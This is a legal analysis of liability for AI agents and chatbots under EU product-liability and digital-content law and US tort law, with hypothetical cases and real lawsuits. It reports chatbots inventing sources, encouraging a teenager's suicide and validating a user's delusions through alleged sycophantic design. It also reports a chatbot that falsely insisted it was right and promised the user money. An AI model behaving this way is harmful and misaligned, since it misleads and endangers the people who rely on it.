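The €12,000 is pure economic loss, which recital 24 excludes. The European Law Institute gives loss caused by flawed investment software as an example. Marta's best option is a contract claim. *Economic Loss in the E.U* (2006) explains that contractual liability, unlike liability outside contract, in principle covers such losses without restriction. In practice, the provider will probably rely on terms that limit its liability. Outside contract, most European legal systems require something more than carelessness, such as fraud. French law does not separate pure economic loss from physical harm in this way, but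 it generally prevents the parties to a contract from suing each other on any other basis, so the provider's terms would still apply to Marta's claim.

Her bank may not want to bear the loss either. In the United States, JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear the resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* (2026) reported that the bank is also blocking outside agents from customer accounts. Citi and Bank of America had given similar warnings by late November, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026). These warnings do not determine what a European bank owes its customers.

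The €240 subscription is the price of the defective product, so Marta has to seek a refund under contract or consumer law.

Recital 24 also excludes privacy infringements and discrimination, which "should not by themselves trigger liability". If the agent turns down a cleaner because of her nationality, the cleaner has to rely on anti-discrimination law. But the words "by themselves" leave some room for argument. If the agent sends Marta's medical records to her clients and she develops diagnosed depression, the illness is on the list even though the leak is not. She would still have to show that the agent was unsafe in that respect.

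Articles 2 and 6 preserve a victim's claims under other laws, including claims that a manufacturer acted carelessly. A court may therefore have to distinguish liability for a defective product from liability for wrongfully marketing one. Wagner admits that this distinction may seem too fine, but considers it unavoidable because the excluded interests would otherwise have no protection.

### Why a company cannot claim for itself

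Marta can claim for her burns even though she is in business, because Article 5 protects every natural person (a human being, not a company or other organisation). A company that owned the kitchen would have no claim of its own under the PLD. A company can only take over someone else's claim, as Marta's home insurer could after paying for the repairs.

The exclusion of business property comes from the 1985 directive, whose drafters saw product liability as a form of consumer protection. Wagner describes it as a concession to industry in return for supposedly strict liability. He considers it unjustifiable, and gives the example of a defective bicycle that makes two cars swerve and collide, one private and one used only for work. The bicycle's manufacturer must compensate only the private car's owner, even though the bicycle was equally dangerous to both cars and the manufacturer could not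 have known which cars would be nearby.

Member states can extend the same liability to business property through their own laws. France did so when it implemented the 1985 directive, and the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted in 2009 that this is allowed.

### When a person takes the last step

The agent started the fire without Marta's help. In a different case, a pan of oil catches fire while she is cooking, and she asks the agent what to do. It tells her to pour water on the oil. She does, and the flames shoot up and burn her. The agent is probably defective, but the company will argue that Marta's own action caused the burns.

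The PLD leaves this dispute to national law. According to the European Law Institute, it is not enough that the injury would not have happened without the defect; the link between them must also meet a further test, which national laws describe differently. Some require the injury to be an "adequate" consequence, roughly one that such a defect tends to produce, while others require it to be foreseeable or sufficiently direct. A foreseeability test favours Marta, because someone who asks how to put out a fire is likely to follow the answer, but a strict test of directness favours the company, because she poured the water. EU law requires only that national rules do not undermine the effectiveness of the directive.

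Article 10(3) presumes causation when the damage is typical of the defect, which should help Marta. Under recital 47, courts judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, and burns are a typical result of bad advice about burning oil. It is harder to say what typically follows when a chatbot encourages suicide, and European courts will at first have few cases to compare. Recital 46 describes this presumption and the wider one in Article 10(4) as presumptions of fact. If a national court holds as a matter of law that a person's free decision breaks the causal chain, it is doubtful whether either presumption helps.

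Under Article 13, Marta's own fault can reduce her compensation, as can the fault of someone she is responsible for, possibly her young son, but a neighbour's part in the accident cannot. Article 13 applies only if the defect was also a cause of the damage. If a neighbour follows the agent's advice and the flames burn Marta, a court must first decide under national law whether the neighbour's decision broke the chain of causation. The same question arises if a chatbot suggests suicide to a boy whose classmates are bullying him. The bullying does not reduce the company's liability if the chatbot's defect still counts as a cause.

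Countries also differ where nobody can tell whether the defect changed the outcome. Suppose a skin cancer app wrongly reassures a woman with melanoma, the delay reduces her chance of recovery from 80 to 50 per cent, and she dies. French courts compensate for a lost chance in product liability cases, as Wagner notes, so her family might receive roughly 30 per cent of the full amount. A court that requires proof that the app caused her death might award nothing, since she might have died anyway.

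### Safety risks and fundamental-rights risks

Christiane Wendehorst, a professor in Vienna and a main author of the European Law Institute's paper, divides the risks of AI into two broad kinds. Safety risks are physical and include death, injury and property damage. She also counts damage to data and disruption of other digital systems. Fundamental-rights risks are social and include discrimination, manipulation, exploitation and humiliation. These harms are mainly non-economic and do not result from physical harm.

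Article 6 covers most of the safety risks, but hardly any of the fundamental-rights risks. It is narrower than Wendehorst's idea of safety because it excludes data used for work. In her view, when software erases a firm's customer records, the law should treat the loss like the destruction of the firm's paper files.

Wendehorst does not see a clear-cut division between safety risks and social risks. She treats diagnosed depression as a safety risk, but stress without an illness as a social one. If an AI system manipulates a shopper into paying too much, the shopper suffers pure economic loss. She places this loss closer to the fundamental-rights risks because the law usually compensates it only where someone has behaved wrongfully.

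Wendehorst's main concern is that liability law deals mostly with safety, a risk that even a kettle poses, while fundamental-rights risks such as discrimination are more specific to AI. But she does not think legislators can simply add these risks to product liability, because product law has a settled idea of safety and no equivalent for fundamental rights. For example, an AI system that correctly advises an employer against an unsuitable candidate costs the candidate a salary without wronging anyone. She finds it easier to attach liability to the breach of specific rules, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

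### Should the list be closed?

Wagner also defends the exclusion of privacy violations and pure economic loss. Lawyers largely agree on what counts as an injury or as damaged property, and national laws differ little. But whether a chatbot's statement violates someone's privacy depends on weighing that person's interests against freedom of expression, and a test of a product's features is badly suited to that. Liability for every financial loss would upset how contracts divide risk. A company that charges €240 a year for a household agent has probably not set its price to cover its customers' investment losses.

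A closed list also makes liability easier to predict and therefore to insure. A kitchen fire usually damages one home, whereas an error in an investment agent could lose money for a million customers at once. The list matters more now because legislators have removed other limits. The 1985 directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability, as Germany did, but the PLD does not.

Even limited extensions of liability cost money. *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, cites a rough European Commission estimate that including software, covering more types of damage and easing the rules on proof would together raise liability insurance premiums by 25 per cent on average. The estimate does not separate the three changes, so it is weak evidence of what an open list of recoverable losses would cost.

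One argument against a closed list is that it distorts manufacturers' incentives. Wagner argues that manufacturers should bear the full cost of accidents because they control how their software behaves. Marta's provider is strictly liable for the €7,000 kitchen but not for the €12,000 investment, so the PLD gives it more reason to prevent the smaller loss. Contract law may make up some of the difference, but the provider writes the contract and may use it to exclude liability, which it cannot do under the PLD. A closed list also leaves the excluded losses to national laws, whose differences the directive's drafters wanted to reduce. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such national claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it.

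These objections are stronger for some exclusions than for others. Privacy and pure economic loss raise questions that cannot be resolved by a test of product safety. Deleted client files raise no such questions, because a court can identify them as easily as deleted photographs and can usually value them more easily.

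## What can a consumer claim when AI works badly but hurts nobody?

Marta needed a contract claim to get back the €240 she paid for her household agent. When an AI system is merely disappointing, a contract claim is often the only one available.

Jonas, a retired teacher, writes about local history for pleasure. On 1 January he pays €240 for a year's use of a chatbot sold as a research assistant. It cites parish records and journal articles that do not exist, and he spends hours looking for them. In July an update makes its answers shorter and its made-up sources more frequent. Nobody is hurt and no data is lost.

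Jonas's rights come mainly from the European Union's Digital Content Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/770*, which has applied through national laws since January 2022. It covers contracts in which a trader supplies a consumer with digital content, such as an app, or with a digital service.

### Paying with money or with data

A digital service lets a consumer create, process, store or access data in digital form. Chatbots fit that description fairly easily. *AI regulation in B2C contracts for the supply of digital content* (Jacquemin, 2023) gives ChatGPT as an example of an AI system that is itself the subject of the contract.

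Under Article 3, the directive applies if the consumer pays a price or provides personal data. It does not apply to a free service that uses the data only to supply the service or to meet legal requirements, but chatbot companies generally use it for more than that. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the terms of six chatbots as they stood in November 2025. Five of the six companies said they would train their models on users' conversations unless the user opted out, and all six allowed themselves other uses, such as research and analytics. Most people who use a free chatbot therefore probably have rights under the directive.

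The directive excludes healthcare, gambling and financial services, so it may not help Marta with the part of her agent that invests money. It covers translation apps but excludes professional services such as human translation and legal advice, even if the professional uses digital tools. If someone like Marta uses a service partly but not mainly for work, member states decide whether she counts as a consumer.

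### What the chatbot has to deliver

Under Article 7, the chatbot must have the quality and functions that the contract describes. If the contract promises that the chatbot cites only documents from a named archive, citing an invented document is a breach. The chatbot must also suit any particular purpose that Jonas told the trader about and the trader accepted, but people who subscribe by clicking a button rarely get the chance to discuss one. A company can limit its obligations under Article 7 by promising very little. None of the terms that Pandit and colleagues read clearly described what the chatbot could do, and none gave any assurance of accuracy.

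Article 8 protects consumers against contracts of that kind by adding objective requirements like those for the slow kettle. The chatbot must be fit for its normal purposes and have the qualities that are normal for its type and that a consumer can reasonably expect. If the company claims on its website that every answer is "backed by real sources", Jonas can rely on that claim, unless the company shows, for example, that it had corrected the claim just as publicly before he subscribed.

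The service must also match any trial version the trader offered. This could matter if a company runs its best model during the free trial and a cheaper one for subscribers. Under recital 51, outages count as a lack of conformity if they recur or are more than negligible.

### When every competitor has the same fault

Jonas has a strong case if his chatbot invents fifteen references in a hundred and comparable assistants invent two, because his chatbot then lacks a quality that is normal for its type. But Article 8(1)(b) requires only qualities that are both normal and reasonably expected. If comparable assistants also invent fifteen, the company can argue that greater reliability is not normal because no product on the market offers it.

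Ebers (2021), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and EU Consumer Law*, argues that courts need a normative standard, based on what such a product ought to do, rather than one determined just by observing the market. He admitted that courts had little to base it on, because neither legislators nor standards bodies had yet produced rules specifically for AI. He wondered whether it would have been better to let the contract define quality. The EU has since adopted its AI Act. Jacquemin, writing when it was still a proposal, expected a breach of its requirements to count as a lack of conformity. However, the act's accuracy requirements are for high-risk systems, and a history assistant is unlikely to be one.

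Ebers's view seems the better one for a product sold to do a particular job. Fitness for purpose is a separate requirement under Article 8(1)(a), and people normally use a research assistant to find sources that exist. An assistant that fails at this is unfit for that purpose even if its competitors have the same fault. The expectation is also realistic, because a fairly simple program can check whether a cited book appears in a library catalogue.

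The argument is weaker for a general chatbot that people also use for recipes and birthday poems. A court might accept occasional invented references from such a chatbot, unless the company had promised otherwise.

### Does "can make mistakes" lower the standard?

Many chatbot companies do more than post a short notice about mistakes. Five of the six sets of terms in the study by Pandit and colleagues offered the service "as is", with no assurance of quality, accuracy or fitness for purpose, and paying customers got the same terms as everyone else. Under Article 22 of the directive, a term that removes or reduces the consumer's rights in advance does not bind the consumer.

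Under Article 8(5), a company can lower the objective standard only if the consumer expressly and separately accepts a specific shortcoming when the contract is made. Ticking a box is enough, but not if the same tick also accepts the general terms. Ebers concludes that a company cannot lower the standard by describing its AI system in standard terms as "beta software" or as unpredictable. Small print under the chat window does not lower it either, because it is too general and the user does not accept anything by reading it.

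The company might instead ask each new customer to tick a box next to the words "This assistant sometimes invents sources". Jacquemin doubts that Article 8(5) can cover unpredictable output. He argues that the output does not exist when the contract is made, and that consumers cannot agree to a shortcoming they are unaware of.

This may go too far. Nobody can predict a particular false reference, but the assistant's tendency to produce them exists on the day of sale, and the company can measure it. If the company told Jonas that about one reference in ten is false, he could decide whether the assistant was still worth €240. A warning that "AI can be unpredictable" would not help him decide.

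Notices may still have an indirect effect. A consumer's reasonable expectations depend partly on the nature of the service, and most users presumably know by now that chatbots make mistakes. That is a good reason not to require perfect accuracy, but it does not excuse every error rate.

### Proving that the chatbot falls short

The consumer has to provide evidence that the service does not conform (recital 59), but the trader has to prove that it was not already faulty at the relevant time (Article 12). This rule covers faults that appear within a year of a one-off supply, such as a program download, and faults that appear at any time during a subscription. Ebers expects consumers to have significant problems in practice because they usually still have to prove the fault itself, which is hard when AI systems are opaque and may change as they learn.

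Invented sources are among the easier faults to prove, since a librarian can confirm that a journal never published the cited article. It is harder to prove that answers have become vaguer. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so a few saved conversations show that it made mistakes, but not how often it makes them. The company probably has figures on this, but the directive, unlike the PLD, gives Jonas no right to see them.

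### Repair first, then money

Under Article 14, Jonas must normally give the company a chance to fix the chatbot. The company can choose how to fix it, but must do so free of charge, within a reasonable time and without significant inconvenience to him. He can ask for a price reduction or end the contract if the company fails to fix the fault, the fault comes back, or a fix is impossible or disproportionately expensive.

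The consumer can also do so immediately if the fault is serious enough. Recital 65 gives the example of anti-virus software that is itself infected with viruses. An AI research assistant that makes up its findings is arguably similar, because it fails at the main thing it was sold to do.

A company might argue in its defence that nobody knows how to stop language models inventing things. This may help to show that the fault is normal. But if the court still finds a lack of conformity, the company has admitted that it cannot repair the chatbot, so Jonas can go straight to a price reduction or a refund.

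Suppose he ends the contract on 30 September. If the chatbot was faulty from the start, he gets back the whole €240, even though he used it for nine months. If it became faulty only after the July update, he gets €60 for July to September and €60 for the remaining three months. If he prefers to keep the chatbot, and it is worth a quarter less than it should be, the price falls by €5 a month. The company must pay any refund within 14 days. He cannot end a paid contract over a minor fault, but the company has to prove the fault is minor.

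When the contract ends, the consumer can also ask for the material he uploaded or created, and the company must generally stop using it. As an exception, the company may keep using material that it has combined with other data and cannot reasonably separate. Companies will presumably rely on this exception for text they have already used to train a model. If the text contains personal data, data protection law applies instead.

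### An update that makes the chatbot worse

Like the seller of a smart kettle, the company must supply the updates that keep the chatbot in conformity, in this case for as long as the subscription lasts. If an update makes the chatbot fall below the standard in Articles 7 and 8, Jonas has all the remedies just described. If the update only makes an excellent chatbot average, it can still conform to the contract, so his claim would depend on Article 19.

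Article 19 allows a trader to change a continuing service beyond what conformity requires if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it. The trader must also inform the consumer clearly and must not charge extra. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the trader must give reasonable notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever comes later. If Jonas left at the end of July, he should get back about €100 for the remaining five months. He could not end the contract on this ground if the trader let him keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still conformed.

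The trader needs a valid reason for the change, but this condition is not very strict. Recital 75 mentions adapting to a new technical environment or to more users, so a company with overloaded servers could perhaps justify switching everyone to a smaller, cheaper model. Jacquemin objects that a consumer who wants to keep the service he bought is not really free to refuse the change, since his only alternative is to leave.

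The rules on notice are stricter, and common contract terms do not seem to meet them. All six companies in the study by Pandit and colleagues promised 30 days' notice of changes to their terms, but reserved the right to change the service itself without notice. The study describes this as potentially unfair under the EU's separate directive on unfair contract terms. If a company replaces the model without notice, customers' 30 days to leave arguably do not begin until it tells them. Article 19 doesn't specify a remedy for a change that breaks these rules but leaves the service in conformity, so national contract law would have to provide one.

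### Devices with built-in AI

If Jonas buys a smart speaker with a voice assistant, his rights come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/771* (2019), which also covers ordinary goods such as kettles. The directive covers the speaker's software if the speaker cannot perform its functions without it and the sales contract includes it. If it is unclear whether the contract includes the software, the law presumes that it does. A chatbot app that Jonas later downloads to his phone falls under a separate contract, governed by the Digital Content Directive.

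Ebers explains that the buyer's main advantage is having only one party to claim against. The shop is responsible for the speaker and its assistant, even if another company runs the assistant. If the contract includes a continuing digital service, the shop is liable for faults in that service for at least two years, or for the length of the contract if that is longer. The shop must also supply updates that it usually cannot write itself, and Jacquemin would have preferred to place that duty on the company that provides the software. He also notes that the sales directive has no equivalent of Article 19.

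The amended directive favours repair. If the buyer chooses to have the speaker repaired, the directive extends the seller's liability period once, by 12 months. The seller must tell the buyer about the extension beforehand.

### Why few people will claim

If Jonas's research assistant is a small company's app built on a large developer's model, he has to claim against the small company, because his contract is with it. That company can try to recover its costs from the developer under national law.

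People who use a free chatbot can demand a fix or end the contract, even over a minor fault, but they can't get a price reduction because they paid nothing. The right to end the contract is worth little to them, since they can stop using the chatbot at any time.

Compensation for further losses depends on national law. Suppose Jonas prints a pamphlet with three invented references and pays €150 to reprint it. Under recital 73, compensation should put him in the position he would have been in had the service conformed, but the directive leaves the details to member states. Koch and colleagues gave the same gap in sales law as an example of poor coordination with product liability. The provider's terms may limit damages, for example to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. According to Jacquemin, such limits are lawful unless they are unfair or conflict with mandatory law. A national court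 might also reduce the award because Jonas ignored a notice telling him to check the sources.

The small sums involved are probably the biggest obstacle. If the chatbot has been worth a quarter less since July, Jonas can claim €30 for the rest of the year, and few people would go to court for that. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that there have been no AI-related consumer cases in Indian courts, and suggests that the reasons may be low awareness and a lack of technical capacity among enforcement bodies. India's consumer law also excludes free services.

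Collective actions can make small claims worth bringing, since €30 each for 100,000 subscribers is €3 million. Article 21 of the Digital Content Directive requires member states to let at least one type of body, such as public authorities or consumer organisations, take action to enforce the rules. The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 goes further by letting approved organisations seek refunds and price reductions for groups of consumers, as well as orders to stop a practice. Member states can choose whether consumers have to opt in or are included automatically, but consumers who live outside the country where the action is brought must opt in.

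A collective action suits some AI faults better than others. If a company switches all its subscribers to a weaker model on the same day, they all have the same complaint. If users complain that the model invented sources, the company will argue that each user asked different questions and got different answers.

### What courts and authorities have decided

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China has ruled on a chatbot's wrong answer that caused little or no loss. In June 2025 a man used the chatbot to look up a university for his sibling's college application, and it gave him false information about the campus. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that the chatbot insisted it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. According to the lawyer Ivy Liang, it also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou court, and he did.

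The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. It held that the chatbot's promise did not express any legal intention of the company. According to the news site Sixth Tone, the court classed the output as a service rather than a product, so a user must prove that the developer was at fault and that the error caused actual harm. The claim was in tort, the law of wrongs outside contract. A European subscriber seeking a price reduction would not have to prove fault or harm.

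Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, investigated the companies behind the chatbots DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI over "hallucinations" (false or invented output). It treated them as a question of misleading information under the law on unfair commercial practices. In April 2026 it announced that it had closed all three cases after the companies made binding commitments to inform users better. It found no infringement and imposed no fines, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026).

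GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* reports that DeepSeek agreed to display a permanent notice in Italian below the input box, telling users to check the answers. The notice may prevent users from being misled, but under Article 8(5) it does not lower the quality they are entitled to. The authority did not decide how accurate a chatbot has to be.

### Britain and the United States

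Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has its own chapter on digital content, which must be of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. A trader cannot exclude these rights, although a consumer cannot complain about a defect that the trader specifically pointed out before the sale. The consumer can claim repair or replacement, and then a price reduction of up to the full price. Unlike the EU directive, the act does not let the consumer end the contract because of poor quality.

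The British quality rules generally apply only when the consumer pays money, so someone who provides only personal data has no claim under them. Even free content can lead to a claim if it damages the consumer's device or other digital content and the trader did not take reasonable care. It is uncertain whether a chatbot on a company's servers is digital content or a service. If it is a service, the company only has to perform it with reasonable care and skill, so Jonas might have to show that the company was careless.

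American buyers have implied warranties. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly all states have adopted in some form, a merchant implicitly promises that goods are fit for their ordinary purposes. But the seller can exclude this promise with conspicuous wording or by selling the goods "as is", a phrase that has little effect in a European consumer contract. Some states restrict such disclaimers in consumer sales, and a federal law, the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, prevents a company that gives a written warranty on a consumer product from disclaiming the implied ones. Both laws were written for physical goods, and a subscription to an online chatbot may fall outside them. The "as is" clause could therefore leave an American in Jonas's position with no warranty claim.

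## How do US courts draw the line for software and chatbots?

If a chatbot keeps inventing sources and the contract disclaims every warranty, an American user might sue the company in tort instead. The user would probably lose because of the economic loss rule, which reserves tort law for injuries and damage to property other than the product itself. Judges developed the rule in cases about trucks and ships' engines. With chatbots, they also have to decide whether the chatbot is a product, and whether the complaint is about the product or the words it produced.

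### A truck and four tankers

Daniel Seely, the buyer in *Seely v. White Motor Co*, got his truck in October 1959. It bounced violently, a fault called "galloping", and eleven months of repairs did not fix it. Seely stopped paying, and the dealer repossessed it. The trial court awarded him $20,899.84 for breach of an express warranty, which covered his lost profits and the $11,659.44 he had paid towards the price. The Supreme Court of California upheld the award in 1965, but Traynor based it on the manufacturer's promise, not on strict liability. If the company had sold the truck "as is", it would not have owed Seely anything for his lost business.

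The truck had also overturned. Traynor agreed that strict liability could cover physical damage to property, but Seely did not recover the cost of repairing the truck because he had not proved that the defect caused the accident. The same defect could therefore lead to a claim in contract or in tort, depending on the loss.

In *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc.* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court adopted a similar rule for shipping. Turbines that cost $1.4 million each had malfunctioned on four supertankers, and the companies that chartered the ships wanted more than $8 million for repairs and lost income. The faults hurt nobody and damaged only the turbines. The charterers had taken the ships "as is" and had no warranty claim of their own, so they sued in tort. The court unanimously held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty in tort to stop a product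 from damaging itself.

The court warned that without a limit on tort liability, "contract law would drown in a sea of tort". It reasoned that an injury can overwhelm a person who is not prepared for it, whereas a business can insure against a broken turbine. Buyer and manufacturer can also agree on who bears that risk, and a buyer who accepts more of it pays less. Tort liability for lost income would also be hard to contain, because the charterers' customers could claim for their delays, and so could those customers' own customers.

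Some judges had preferred a compromise that let "endangered" users sue in tort, but not "disappointed" ones. One of the tankers had lost much of its power in a severe storm in the Gulf of Alaska, and a lower-court judge would have let its charterer claim for this "near miss". The Supreme Court refused, because manufacturers could not plan around a rule that depended on the degree of risk. A claim in American tort law therefore depends on the harm that happened, and not just on the danger. If a household agent switches on the hob under a pan of oil and the owner turns it off in time, under this approach she cannot sue in tort for the money she spent on the agent, even though it was dangerous.

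*East River* binds courts only in maritime cases, but it follows the approach most state courts were already taking in other cases. States apply the rule with different exceptions, so a consumer may do better in one state than in another.

Lawyers also dispute where a product ends and "other property" begins. In *Saratoga Fishing Co. v. J. M. Martinac & Co* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held that equipment the first owner had added to a fishing vessel was other property, so a later owner could recover for it when the vessel was lost. By the same reasoning, a hob that someone connects to an AI agent is other property if the agent destroys it. It is less clear whether deleted photographs count as property, because American courts have disagreed about whether data is tangible. The EU's Product Liability Directive (PLD) avoids that argument by listing data separately.

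### Tangible things and information

Strict liability applies only to products, and American judges often look for a definition in the Restatements of Torts. These are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. They are not binding, but many state courts have adopted parts of them. The second Restatement, published in 1965, imposed strict liability for products that are unreasonably dangerous to users or their property. It gave examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but did not define the term.

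The third Restatement, published in 1998, defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, can qualify if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Software can qualify only by this analogy, whereas the PLD lists it as a product.

Courts have generally refused to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, eaten what they picked and needed liver transplants. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass. The court suggested that software might also be a product when it fails to produce the result it was designed for. The comparison helps with a navigation program, but a general chatbot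 is harder to classify because some of its answers can work like a chart and others like an encyclopedia.

*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) explains that courts excluded services from strict liability mainly to protect professionals who exercise judgement, such as doctors and architects. It quotes a California court that described a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance". A chatbot's reply does not fit well as either a product or a service, because it is not a physical article and no human writes it.

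Sharkey would instead ask whether a claim arises from something that exposes society to grave and widespread harm. AI counts as a product under that test because it can cause harm on a massive scale. This follows the history of product liability quite closely, since judges expanded it in response to cars and then to mass production. But the test could make classification depend on a company's size, even though a chatbot with 500 users may be as dangerous to each of them as one with 500 million.

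### Separating the app from the words

Judges have mostly taken a narrower approach and asked which part of the software caused the harm. After a Lyft driver hit someone, a Florida trial court held in 2022 that Lyft's app was a product, because the victim claimed that the app had distracted the driver, not that it expressed a harmful idea. In 2023, a California state court called Facebook a service but did not consider whether its recommendation algorithms might be products. Later that year, a federal court in California decided that some functions of social media platforms were similar enough to tangible property to support product liability claims.

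The first major chatbot ruling took the same approach. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character A.I. in April 2023. The app let users talk to chatbots that imitated fictional characters and other people, and he became attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother's complaint, he became addicted to the app within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media for his problems. In February 2024 he told the character that he could "come home" to her right away. The chatbot encouraged him to do so, and moments later he took his own life.

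His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. Some of her complaints concerned what the chatbots had written about sex and suicide. Others concerned the app's design: it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. The court held that Character A.I. was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it.

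The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, so the judge had to assume that everything Garcia alleged was true. She did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused the boy's death. She accepted that the companies could owe users a duty of care, because they had released something that created a foreseeable risk and could control it. Garcia could therefore also sue for negligence, which does not depend on calling the app a product.

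Courts may be unable to fully separate design from expression in a chatbot. A social network company designs the feed while other people write the posts, but a chatbot company both builds the app and trains the model that produces the text. If a character says "Mmmmmm" before telling a child that it loves him, the hesitation is a design choice according to Garcia's complaint, but a novelist would call it dialogue. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A lawyer could say this about nearly anything a chatbot writes, which would leave very little for the exception for ideas and expressions to exclude. But if courts treated every word as expression, they would exclude from product liability the part of a chatbot most likely to hurt someone. The European Law Institute's test, which depends on whether the AI system composed the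 dangerous advice or only displayed someone else's, seems easier to apply.

### Free speech and Section 230

Two defences push American plaintiffs towards complaints about design. One is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and is partly why courts don't treat books as products. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. The judge let the company rely on its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything.

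*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls this analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. If a higher court decides that chatbot output is protected speech, plaintiffs will have to rely more heavily on features such as age checks. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warned that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. No higher court will review the ruling, because Garcia and the companies settled on undisclosed terms in January 2026.

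The other defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. It is a strong defence for social networks against claims about posts, so users sue over the network's design instead. It is weaker for chatbots, because the company's own model produces the text. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) considers the defence highly unlikely to succeed for AI companies.

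### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

A social media case shows that a plaintiff can win without proving that software is a product. A young woman known in court as K.G.M. said that she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had harmed her mental health. Her case was one of many that California had coordinated in Los Angeles. In an earlier ruling in that proceeding, *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court rejected the strict product liability claims but allowed the plaintiffs to sue for negligence.

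In March 2026 the jury found that Meta (which owns Instagram) and YouTube had been negligent in how they designed or operated their platforms, and had failed to warn users of the danger. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, 70 per cent of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. A jury's verdict does not set a precedent, but it gives companies a reason to take negligence claims about design seriously.

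K.G.M. had to prove carelessness, but in design cases the difference between negligence and strict liability is smaller in the United States than in Europe. According to Sharkey, most American courts now judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer acted reasonably. A company that can show it made a sensible compromise has a reasonable chance of winning under either theory.

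### Is ChatGPT a product?

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam took his own life. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they sued for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They also argue that OpenAI had technology that could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This argument is about ChatGPT's design because it concerns which safeguards OpenAI included.

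The Raines also argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. California allows this argument as an alternative to weighing risks and benefits. This test resembles the European one, although the PLD's standard is the safety the public is entitled to expect.

In February 2026 a California court ordered twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', to proceed together in San Francisco. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicidal thoughts, reinforced delusions or gave people information on how to harm themselves, and some blame a "sycophantic design". By 1 December Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated cases before him, including one brought by the father of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Eight state attorneys general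 filed separate suits against OpenAI in October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its court filings. If Judge Schulman agrees, the families will lose their strict liability claims. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have typically viewed software as a service, which gives OpenAI's argument some support. ChatGPT also runs on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI can change it at any time. But OpenAI supplies the same model to hundreds of millions of people and does not exercise professional judgement about any of them. In that respect it is more like a car manufacturer than an architect. Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central issue in the coordinated cases at the beginning of December 2026. Congress could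 settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products.

The families' negligence claims could survive even if OpenAI wins this argument, as K.G.M.'s did. Classification may matter more to people who never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that, according to one lawsuit, the chatbot had validated his belief that she was spying on him. The executor of Adams's estate is suing in the coordinated proceeding, and Soelberg's estate has a separate federal case, which OpenAI failed to stop. Adams had no contract with OpenAI relevant to her death. If ChatGPT is a product, her estate can use the rule that a manufacturer is strictly liable to foreseeable bystanders.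 If it is a service, the estate has to show that OpenAI owed her a duty of care and breached it.

### When the only harm is a legal bill

Tort law plainly covers the kind of harm in the suicide cases. An insurer's lawsuit against OpenAI tests how the law treats a chatbot that costs a stranger money but does no physical damage.

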